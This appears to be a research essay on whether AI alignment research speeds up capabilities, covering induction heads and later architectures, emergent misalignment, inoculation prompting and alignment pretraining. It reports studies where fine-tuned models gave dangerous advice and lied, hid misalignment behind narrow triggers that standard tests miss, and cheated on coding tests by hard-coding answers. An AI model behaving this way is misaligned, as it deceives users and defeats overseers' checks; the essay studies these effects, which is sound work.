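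A 2026 forum post about a related plan raises a consistency problem for people who rely on this objection. The plan is to deliberately speed up the abilities that AI systems would need to do safety research, such as reasoning about questions with no checkable answer. Its supporters are often confident that the work is tractable and that AI companies are neglecting it. When asked whether it would speed up AI progress in general, some of them answer that companies have invested billions and already found the easy gains. The post's author finds it hard to believe at once that the work is very tractable, that it overlaps with capabilities research, and that no easy capability gains remain.

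The challenge also applies to inner alignment research. If a researcher expects a small team to work out how training sets a model's goals, and agrees that companies would want to know, they can't just assume that companies have no easy gains left. Saying that the topic is neglected doesn't help, because easy gains are most likely to remain where few people have looked.

A better reply is that "tractable" can mean different things to different people. Learning that a model deceives its users once in 10,000 conversations, and which documents caused it, might be a major result for a safety team and barely affect a company's sales. Anyone who makes this reply has to argue that the overlap is small for the particular finding, which brings the discussion back to Ngo's distinctions. The post seems to accept something like this reply. It warns about dual use throughout, but suggests that a systematic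 effort to understand midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, would be less risky than accelerating those abilities.

### A theory of values that leaves out skill

To separate what is inherent in the subject from what depends on current habits, we can imagine a complete theory of which values training instils. From the data, reward and starting weights, it predicts what a model will aim at in any situation, but gives no information about whether the model will succeed. If any knowledge about training is useful only for safety, this theory should be.

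A theory might predict a model's goals without predicting its abilities. In CoinRun, for example, one can predict that an agent will head right without knowing whether it can clear the next obstacle. Richer values are harder to separate from ability. A model can't aim at honesty unless it has learned to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, so a theory that predicts this aim must also predict some of that learning.

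Steven Byrnes, who applies neuroscience to AI safety, describes a similar dependence in people. In *Two subsystems*, part of a series on brain-like AI last revised in 2026, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up over 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits and sends the rewards that guide learning. The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to a concept like debt, so a person's wish to get out of debt comes from both innate drives and learned concepts, and nobody could predict it from the drives alone.

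Some values also produce skill. Byrnes expects that a brain-like AI would need an innate drive for curiosity early in training, before it has learned that seeking information is useful. A complete theory of values would include curiosity, so developers could use it to instil something that makes a model more capable. Byrnes doesn't think general intelligence requires social instincts such as guilt and compassion, and points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual ones. A theory limited to values of that kind would be incomplete, but developers might learn almost nothing from it about making models more skilled.

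If the theory existed anyway, a developer could still benefit from it by making models more reliable. A model might have the skill for every step of a 100-step job but a 1% chance at each step of pursuing something other than what the user wanted. It would then finish the job as intended 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the theory let the developer cut that chance to 0.1%, the figure would rise to 90% with no change in the model's skill at each step.

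This may not count as a capability gain by Shah and colleagues' standard, but it would to a customer who can now hand over the whole job. More reliable products also bring in money. One commenter on *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* considers this the main way safety work speeds up AI, because people see promise, invest more, and compete harder for further capabilities.

How much a developer would gain depends on why its current models fail. In the example, every failure came from a wrong aim. If the model lacked the skill for step 40, perfect values would not get it past that step. The thought experiment therefore supports inherent dual use in a weak sense, that knowledge about values would almost always have some commercial use, though not necessarily a large one.

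### Inner research compared with outer research

Outer alignment research can also be dual-use, so the argument so far doesn't favour either branch. There is a separate argument that inner alignment research is worse, because its findings could apply more broadly. An objective improves a model only on the tasks it scores, but a finding about how training data determines generalization could apply to any task a model is trained on.

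Byrnes (2023) draws a parallel distinction for neuroscience, and does rank the two sides. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues that researchers should reverse-engineer the hypothalamus and brainstem first, and the cortex and other large learning systems second, ideally after a very long gap. In the opposite order, people would have algorithms capable of general intelligence before anyone knew how to give them a drive such as compassion. Byrnes complains that the researchers with a talent for AI mostly want to know how reward signals update what the brain has learned, whereas Byrnes mainly wants to know how the brain calculates the rewards. How rewards are calculated resembles an outer question, and how they change the learner resembles an inner one, so the ranking seems to count against inner research.

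The parallel is weaker than it looks, because Byrnes wants to delay the discovery of a learning algorithm that nobody has yet, the cortex's. Deep learning developers already have their algorithm, and inner alignment researchers mostly study what it produces. Byrnes considers that kind of study fairly safe even in the brain, and he welcomes detailed maps of the cortex's connections partly because they would mainly record what a brain has learned and only indirectly reveal how it learns. Ngo similarly distinguishes optimizers from the models they produce. Both views give reason to worry about inner alignment research that leads to a better learning algorithm, and less reason to worry about the rest.

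The case against the comparative claim is that the difficulty of specifying what people want has limited how useful AI systems are. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe mathematics as an exception, because a sound proof checker can test for exactly what people want, a valid proof. In many other domains, they write, finding an equally faithful criterion is "itself a central difficulty". Overcoming that difficulty in, say, legal advice would make it possible to train models far more effectively in that domain. Outer research could therefore make AI systems more useful across whole domains at once.

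The breadth argument also compares unlike things. A single objective may be narrow, but outer alignment researchers mostly develop methods for producing objectives, and a method such as learning a reward from human comparisons works for any task that people can judge. Many inner findings concern one model family or one kind of data. Even when an inner finding applies to more tasks, how much it improves each task also matters. A finding that improves 100 tasks by 1% each adds less in total than an objective that improves ten tasks by 20% each.

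The two kinds of research also affect each other's value. As a crude model, suppose usefulness is c × g, where c is how faithfully a training criterion captures a task and g is how well the trained behaviour carries over to real use, both between 0 and 1. An inner finding that raises g by 0.1 adds 0.09 where c is 0.9, but only 0.03 where c is 0.3. An outer finding that raises c by 0.1 adds 0.1 × g, so it helps most where behaviour already carries over well. On this model, which branch has more spillover will differ between domains and can change over time. Each better way of specifying a task that outer researchers find increases what a company could gain from the next inner finding.

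## In-context learning research and new model architectures

The best-known case of safety research helping people design new models began with in-context learning. Inner alignment researchers usually study goals that training builds into a model's weights. But a model that can learn from its prompt might also form an objective while it runs. That objective would depend on the prompt, so developers could miss it if they tested only short prompts.

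Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic give two safety reasons to study in-context learning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). It makes a model's behavior after a long prompt harder to anticipate, and it would be an obvious mechanism for hidden optimization, whether or not any happens today. The researchers wanted to know which parts of a model do the learning, and didn't search for a hidden objective.

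### Induction heads

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are Transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. An attention head compares each token with the earlier ones, gives each earlier one a weight, and passes on information from those with the highest weights.

An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. After the sequence A B … A, it makes B more likely as the next token, whatever A and B are. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds to each token a record of the token before it, so B is marked as preceded by A. When A appears again, the induction head gives B a high weight because of this mark and raises its probability.

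Olsson and colleagues illustrate the effect with the opening of *Harry Potter*. Once a model has induction heads, it gets better at completing "Dursleys" when the name comes up again, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times it appeared earlier.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. In models with at least two layers, the gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth tokens of training, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability (e^0.4) at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for large models is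 1–2% of the way through training.

The team also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning. A one-layer model can't normally form induction heads, because the mechanism requires two heads in different layers. The researchers changed the architecture so that each token's key, which a head uses to compare it with other tokens, could include some of the previous token's key. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The team also removed individual heads from small trained models and found that, in models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. The evidence for large models is weaker, because it is mostly correlational and the team had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training.

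Later work supports the account in small models. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a sudden drop in loss coincided with the formation of induction heads, and accuracy on a synthetic task rose to 99.99%. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified Transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training could move the weights in only 19 dimensions, and found in experiments that three of these accounted for the induction head. The time before the head appeared grew with the square of the context length.

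That last result probably has little capability spillover. It suggests starting training on short sequences, but developers often do that already because short sequences require less compute.

### H3 and associative recall

Attention is expensive on long texts. Because each token is compared with every earlier one, the work grows with the square of the sequence length N. A state space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token:

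x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the input, x_i is the state, y_i is the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. These models process long sequences efficiently, but in 2022 they were clearly worse than Transformers at predicting text.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tasks to find where state space models fell short of attention. In the induction head task, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and should answer "2". Fu and colleagues say that Olsson and colleagues' work inspired these tests. Attention scored 100% on both. Of two existing state space models, S4D scored 35.6% on induction head and 86.0% on associative recall, and Gated State Spaces scored 6.8% and 78.0%. Fu and colleagues concluded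 that such models had trouble remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens far apart.

They designed a layer called H3 to do both. It computes three signals from the input, Q, K and V, and combines them as

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. SSM_shift is a state space model that stores the last few tokens, and SSM_diag is one that can store something for the rest of the sequence. In the example above, when "2" arrives, SSM_shift indicates that the previous token was "a", and the first multiplication lets "2" into long-term storage. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q releases the "2". SSM_shift thus does the same job as the earlier head in an induction pair. H3 scored 100% on the induction head task and 99.8% on associative recall.

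The fastest-growing part of H3's computation is proportional to N log N, where N is the sequence length in tokens. Increasing the length from 2,048 to 65,536 tokens multiplies N² by 1,024 but N log N by only about 47.

Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters (weights) on ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A Transformer with attention in all 12 layers scored 20.6.

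| Design | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points. With two attention layers in each model, its lead shrank to 0.2. The H3 layer, which was inspired by the recall tests, was therefore a real improvement, but the older Gated State Spaces design would also have beaten the Transformer if it kept a little attention.

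The advantage persisted in larger models. A hybrid of H3 and attention with 2.7 billion parameters had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a publicly available Transformer of the same size. This comparison is less controlled than the one in the table, because Fu and colleagues didn't train GPT-Neo themselves under the same conditions. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar Transformer.

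### Hyena and the grokking papers

An overlapping team tried to do without the remaining attention layers. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, built a layer that alternates two cheap operations. One is a long convolution, which adds up all the earlier inputs with weights that depend on how far back they are. The other is gating, which multiplies the result by a signal computed from the current input. If v and xⁿ are signals computed from the input, and hⁿ is a learned set of convolution weights, then the layer computes

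z¹_t = v_t

zⁿ⁺¹_t = xⁿ_t · (hⁿ ∗ zⁿ)_t

and outputs the last z. H3 is a special case with two rounds, and Gated State Spaces is one with a single round. Each round's convolution takes time proportional to N log N.

Recall tests played a bigger part in Hyena's design than in H3's. The team compared ways of specifying the convolution weights by testing the resulting models on associative recall, with longer sequences and larger vocabularies than before. Hyena got 97.2% right on sequences of 131,000 tokens, compared with 0.6% for H3. At a fixed sequence length, the designs ranked in the same order on the toy tasks as on the Pile.

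The language results were good but less dramatic. At 125 million parameters, Hyena and a Transformer both had a perplexity of 18.6 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At 355 million parameters, after 15 billion tokens of the Pile, Hyena's perplexity was 9.2 and the Transformer's was 9.1. Hyena used 3.93 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 18% fewer than the Transformer's 4.77 × 10¹⁹, which the paper rounds to 20%. In the smaller pair of models trained on the Pile, Hyena used almost as many operations as the Transformer.

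Hyena's speed advantage also depended on sequence length. It became faster than FlashAttention, a highly optimized version of attention, only somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, but was 100 times as fast at 64,000.

In a blog post announcing Hyena, Poli and colleagues wrote that it "would not have been possible without" earlier work, including the induction heads paper and two papers on grokking. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to solve new ones. They also credited H3, other models for long sequences, and earlier methods for specifying convolutions.

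They didn't explain what they took from the grokking papers. They may have taken the idea of including arithmetic among their toy tasks, since networks that grok are typically trained on small arithmetic problems. Neel Nanda, an author of one of the grokking papers, says in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that it would be surprising if the work were directly useful for capabilities. The acknowledgement is only slight evidence against his view, because Hyena's layer doesn't depend on an explanation of grokking.

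### The mesa-layer

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) borrowed the concept of mesa-optimization from Hubinger and colleagues' work on inner alignment. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, they studied how a Transformer trained only to predict the next item in a sequence learns from the items it has already seen.

In their simplest experiment, each item was a list of numbers, produced by multiplying the previous item by a matrix W and adding noise. Every sequence had its own random W. A model therefore couldn't memorize W during training, and had to estimate it afresh from each sequence. The team's hypothesis was that the model does so by reducing an internal loss

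L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ_{t'<t} ‖s_{t'+1} − Φ s_{t'}‖²

where s_t is the item at step t and Φ is the model's current estimate of W. They proved that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on this loss, meaning one small change to Φ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Trained one-layer models did almost exactly this, and deeper models behaved much like several steps of a related algorithm. The first layer of a standard Transformer paired each item with the one before it, just as the first head in an induction pair does.

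This is literally mesa-optimization, since the model contains an optimizer with its own objective. But that objective is only to predict the rest of the sequence, which is also what the developers trained the model to do. The experiments therefore don't show that a model can form an unwanted goal while it runs. The authors also don't think their evidence is enough to establish that ordinary language models work this way.

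The theory did suggest a new layer. If a Transformer needs many layers to approximate the best Φ, a purpose-built layer could find it in one. For each token, the mesa-layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q. It finds the matrix that best turns all the keys so far into their values, and applies it to the query:

Φ̂_t = argmin_Φ [ ½ Σ_{t'≤t} ‖v_{t'} − Φ k_{t'}‖² + ‖Φ‖² / (2λ) ]

output_t = Φ̂_t q_t

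The last term in the brackets keeps Φ from becoming too large.

An example with single numbers shows how this differs from layers that use less compute. Suppose the keys so far are 1 and 2, with values 2 and 5. If we ignore the last term, the best Φ is (1 × 2 + 2 × 5) / (1² + 2²) = 2.4, so a query of 3 gives 7.2. Linear attention, the simplest of these designs, leaves out the division, so its Φ is 12 and the same query gives 36. DeltaNet, a design from 2021, takes one gradient descent step per pair. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.2, it reaches a Φ of 2.08 and gives 6.24.

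On the synthetic sequences, a two-layer model with one attention layer and one mesa-layer outperformed seven-layer Transformers. Small language models built the same way roughly matched standard two-layer Transformers and came close to four-layer ones. But the mesa-layer had to process tokens one at a time, so it couldn't make good use of modern chips, which do many calculations at once.

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, largely removed this obstacle. Their version keeps two running totals:

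G_t = γ_t G_{t−1} + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

H_t = γ_t H_{t−1} + β_t k_t k_tᵀ

γ_t controls how quickly the layer forgets old tokens, and β_t controls how much weight it gives the new one. The output is G_t (H_t + Λ)⁻¹ q_t, where Λ serves the same purpose as the last term in the earlier formula. To avoid inverting a matrix for every token, the layer uses the conjugate gradient method, which gets closer to the answer with each step and can handle many tokens in parallel.

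The team trained models of 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters. At each size, MesaNet had lower perplexity than comparable Transformers and than several other designs with a fixed-size state, including DeltaNet. It also recalled earlier parts of a text better than those other designs, but worse than Transformers.

With k conjugate gradient steps, a MesaNet layer needs about k times as many operations as the simplest linear designs. The team's speed tests of the full model used 15 or 30 steps, but the slowdown was smaller than the increase in operations. Training speed remained competitive. Generation speed did too, because moving data in and out of memory takes up much of the time when a model generates text.

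### What became of these designs

In 2023, *Interpretability externalities case study* gave H3 and Hyena as its examples of spillover, but called this kind of architecture unlikely to become the state of the art.

That forecast was roughly right about H3 and Hyena themselves. Together AI, a company that had worked with the group that developed them, built a 7-billion-parameter model called StripedHyena by combining parts of Transformers and Hyena. The company reported that the model had better quality than Transformers for the same amount of training computation. But Hyena's layer did not become a standard part of large language models.

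Some related architectures did much better. Albert Gu and Tri Dao, the latter of whom had co-led the work on H3, released Mamba in December 2023. It is a state space model whose update depends on the current token, so it can store one token and ignore the next. Gu and Dao used an induction head task, which they credited to Olsson and colleagues, to explain why this selectivity matters and to test it. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the task on sequences of a million.

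Large models now use similar layers. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025), three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet, which combines DeltaNet's update with a gate for forgetting, and the fourth is attention. Alibaba kept this mix of layers for Qwen3.5 in 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025) uses the same ratio with a refined version of Gated DeltaNet. So the forecast was too pessimistic about the wider family of designs, but we can't tell whether the strongest closed models use such layers, because their makers don't publish the architectures.

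These models keep some attention because a state of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information. If a passage is long enough, a model without attention can't repeat it exactly, while a Transformer can refer back to every token. Designers still use recall tests to measure this weakness. Moonshot AI tested Kimi Linear's layer on a harder form of associative recall, in which the model has to look up several keys in one sequence. Researchers from the group behind H3 introduced that form in 2023.

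Safety research contributed much less to the layers themselves. DeltaNet appeared in 2021, a year before the induction heads paper, and its update rule dates from 1960. H3 was not the first model to mix a few attention layers with layers that need less compute, since a Gated State Spaces model had already done so. The later models and the safety work mainly share a way of testing designs.

### Would it have happened anyway?

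Even the associative recall test is older than the safety research. Fu and colleagues trace it to a 2016 paper on fast weights, which are temporary weights that a network sets while it runs. Anyone designing a layer with limited memory could have thought to test its recall. Gu and others had been developing state space models since 2020, and the designers had plenty of reason to look for weak recall because their models were several points of perplexity behind Transformers.

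Olsson and colleagues added a reason to take such a simple test seriously. If induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model that fails at recall will probably be a poor language model, and designers can find this out without an expensive training run. Poli and colleagues say that their toy tasks took at most a few minutes each. The safety work therefore provided motivation and something like a tool, which could have saved a small team a lot of time even though it already knew the test.

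The H3 team would probably still have found the recall problem without the induction heads paper, perhaps a few months later. This is a guess, since the team has confirmed only that the paper was a core motivation.

The mesa-layer is weaker evidence of spillover. In 2023, Marta Garnelo and Wojciech Czarnecki proposed a layer that solves the same least-squares problem, but over the whole sequence at once instead of only the tokens so far. The 2023 mesa-optimization paper describes its own layer as an adaptation of theirs. Its authors had already shown that Transformers can solve regression problems by gradient descent. *MesaNet* mostly explains the layer in terms of fast weights and regression. The inner alignment concept gave the layer its name and may have helped the team frame their hypothesis, but they could have designed the layer without it.

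It's also debatable how much these cases reveal about inner alignment research. Like inner alignment researchers, Olsson and colleagues kept the training objective fixed and studied what developed inside the model, but they studied a skill rather than a goal. Their work is therefore better evidence that understanding training can help capabilities than that understanding learned goals can.

One commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* thinks capability researchers used Anthropic's findings because Anthropic was trying to understand Transformers in general. A separate group that studied only models' values instead found a way to steer a model's behaviour by adding to its internal signals. The commenter therefore recommends research that focuses on values. Others replied that it's unfair to judge exploratory work by how soon it leads to alignment methods, and that such work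 is more likely to help with problems nobody has noticed yet. Two research programmes are too few to establish a pattern, but the commenter's explanation makes sense here. Every language model benefits from better recall, so a finding about how recall works was bound to interest people who design them.

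## Research on how models generalize from training data

Research on generalization is closer to the study of learned goals than the work on induction heads was, because researchers change what a model trains on and then measure how it behaves in situations the training data didn't cover. Several teams have also run ordinary capability tests, mostly to check that a safety method hadn't made their models less capable, and they tended to report any gains as reassurance that it hadn't.

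### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests that the assistant always answered with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

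The effect seems to depend on the intent implied by the training data as well as on the insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes, or when the code was secure. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offers a related explanation: a model learns many personas from its training text, some helpful and some careless or misleading. The researchers found an internal feature for a misaligned persona that controls the effect. If training on insecure code strengthens that persona, the model's answers will change on every topic.

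It's harder to say whether the training also made the models less capable. Betley's misaligned models scored 47.4%, lower than the original model, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But a model can score lower because it lies or because it no longer knows the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the usual tests of emergent misalignment can fail to distinguish the two. Their benchmark measures capability and coherence as well as eight kinds of misbehaviour.

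Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Inoculation Prompting*. Models trained on the insecure code were somewhat less accurate than the original model on two knowledge tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). Models trained on a control dataset did about as badly, so the loss probably comes from fine-tuning on narrow data rather than from misalignment.

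Later studies found ways to limit emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and finds that models usually master the narrow task before they become misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Where developers can't inspect a model partway through training, they can lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Both methods slightly reduce capability compared with full training, but they could let a developer use a model they would otherwise have to discard.

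Diluting bad training data with harmless data can leave misalignment that standard questions rarely reveal. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When told to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, it gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time. With this formatting, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

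In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. A company that judged its products only by standard tests might think it had fixed either model and keep using the training data.

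### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a more deliberate way to train on bad data. The developer adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains on the unchanged answers, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. For example, if the answers contain code that cheats on a test, the training prompt tells the model to write code that works only on that test.

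The explanation is that training changes a model less when the model already expects the answer. If a model gives probability p to the next token in a training answer, the push that training gives to that token's score, the number the model turns into a probability, is

push = 1 − p

Suppose a model starts writing a cheating solution with probability 0.02 after an ordinary request and 0.9 after a request to cheat (the numbers are invented). Training on a cheating solution pushes the model towards cheating by one minus that probability, which is 0.98 without the instruction to cheat and 0.1 with it. The instruction barely raises the probability of the solution's correct Python syntax, so the model keeps learning syntax as before.

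Tan and colleagues tested whether inoculation, which means asking for a trait in the training prompts, could separate two traits that always occur together. They trained a small open model on maths answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. When the training prompts said to respond in Spanish, 75% of the model's later answers to short test questions were in English in all capitals, although it had never trained on an English answer. When the prompts said to use capitals, 96% were in Spanish with normal capitalization. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. Inoculated models did about as well on GPQA and MMLU as models trained on the same data without inoculation.

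The technique does not depend on the unwanted trait being harmful, so a developer could use it to remove any habit that a model picks up from otherwise useful training data.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied what models learn from flawed data. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, which had only been pretrained, on Python solutions that each hard-coded the answer to a single visible test. Afterwards they counted a solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems than before fine-tuning, even though none of the training solutions was correct. When half of the training solutions were correct, the model improved with all the inoculation prompts.

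The other experiments gave mostly similar results. One model learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which reviews mentioning ambiance were always positive. On reviews with the opposite pattern, the best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. In another dataset, the user always proposed the right answer to a maths problem, which taught the model to agree with users. Most of the inoculation prompts that said the user was correct made the model less sycophantic. Many of them slightly reduced its accuracy on that kind of problem but raised its accuracy on a related kind.

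Inoculation lets developers keep using flawed training data. Wichers and colleagues describe the aim as controlling what AI systems learn "even from flawed data", because better supervision can be difficult or expensive. Inoculation counts as a capability gain when compared with training on the same flawed data without it, since the inoculated models were more capable. A developer with plenty of correct solutions would have less use for the method, but others save the cost of cleaning data or repairing tasks. Nobody has published an estimate of that saving, but it could be large. Anthropic has already used inoculation in the reinforcement learning of its production models, after experiments with a model trained on flawed environments. The Decoder reported that blocking every way to cheat in such environments is technically difficult.

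Several limits reduce the benefit. Developers have to know about the flaw in advance. Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "respond" in place of "behave". Wichers and colleagues found that prompts usually work better if they bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often failed to bring out emergent misalignment at all, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. Longer training also seems to weaken the effect, and one model became more willing to follow harmful instructions.

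Inoculated models can still be misaligned in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt could bring back the misbehaviour, and so could harmless prompts of a similar form. Training the model on its own outputs or including reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Someone who wants only a better coding score may not care about this.

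Tan's and Wichers's teams had the idea independently and published in the same month, so without either team, the method would have arrived at about the same time. Measured by time saved, the spillover from each paper alone is therefore close to zero. The spillover from the whole line of research could be much larger, since both teams were working on safety. However, machine learning researchers had been training models to behave differently after different instructions since at least 2019, and someone trying to save money on data might have reached the same method by building on that work.

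### Documents about AI in pretraining data

While the flawed examples in these experiments all showed the model what to do, *Alignment Pretraining* changed what models read about AI systems in general. Its models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. In some versions, the researchers added synthetic research papers, news articles and stories in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

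The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. They had written the synthetic documents to match some of the scenarios and held back others to see whether the effect would generalize.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
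| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random between the two options would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence of a settled disposition either way. The drop to 9% is much harder to explain by chance. The drop also generalized to the held-back scenarios, unlike the effect of the documents about misaligned AI.

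After fine-tuning all the models with ordinary safety data, the researchers told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on the positive documents then chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Strangely, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also behaved better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target, but the result shows how poorly people can still predict the effects of training on such documents.

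The loss of capability was small but not trivial. Across seven tests, the ordinary model averaged 49% after fine-tuning. The model that saw positive documents throughout training averaged 45%, and its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%. The two models that saw the documents only in the final 10% or 1% of training averaged 47% and did slightly better than the ordinary model at grade-school maths. The team trained only one model of each kind, so part of the difference may be random variation. The ordinary web text also came from a collection whose makers had tuned it on several of the same tests, so almost any addition might have lowered the scores.

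None of this is very new to capability researchers. Developers already add extra data on subjects they want a model to be good at and save some of the best data for late in training. *Alignment Pretraining* took a method that was standard for improving capabilities and applied it to behaviour.

### Training for beneficial traits

If bad behaviour can spread from one subject to others, perhaps good behaviour can too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They generated realistic conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, to test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risk. They trained a model with reinforcement learning, using these conversations for 5% of the data and OpenAI's standard mixture for the rest. A baseline model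 received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment, safety and health, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. In a narrower experiment that added only conversations about health, the resulting model avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the baseline.

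As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten alignment and health evaluations, so the effect seems to have come from the rewards and not just the conversations.

They gave the trait-trained model and the baseline four capability tests as well:

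| Test | Baseline | Trait-trained | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| HMMT (competition maths) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

In results from Jagadeesh and colleagues, the model solved about 30% more of the software tasks than a baseline with the same amount of training. They present this under the heading of no capability degradation, which understates it. If this gain holds up, any AI company would want it, regardless of the company's interest in alignment.

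The coding score may have risen because the model cheated less. A coding agent that stops looking for ways around a test may finish more real repairs without knowing anything more about programming. By Shah and colleagues' standard, which counts what a little tuning could bring out as an existing ability, the model would only be making better use of an ability it already had. Less cheating explains the science result less well, since there is no obvious way to cheat on GPQA. The difference might also be partly luck, because the paper appears to compare one training run of each kind. The control can't rule out that rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations would have raised the coding score just as much, because the results given for it cover only alignment and health.

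The trait-trained model's health gains are difficult to classify, but they probably came from making better use of medical knowledge it already had. On HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, the model improved most on factual accuracy, avoiding errors, and giving clinically appropriate guidance, which sound like medical skills. However, it still improved on health evaluations when the researchers removed every health and science conversation from the added data, and it can't have learned more medicine from conversations about law and engineering.

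In one example from the paper, a user who is alone at home and about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, asks only for calming films. The baseline model recommended films. The trait-trained model first warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and suggested asking a doctor or pharmacist how to taper off safely, then recommended films. Presumably both models had the information about withdrawal and differed in whether they raised it, so the change seems better described as alignment than as a capability gain. A factual question that the model answers correctly only after the training is harder to classify, because the improvement could come from greater care or better recall.

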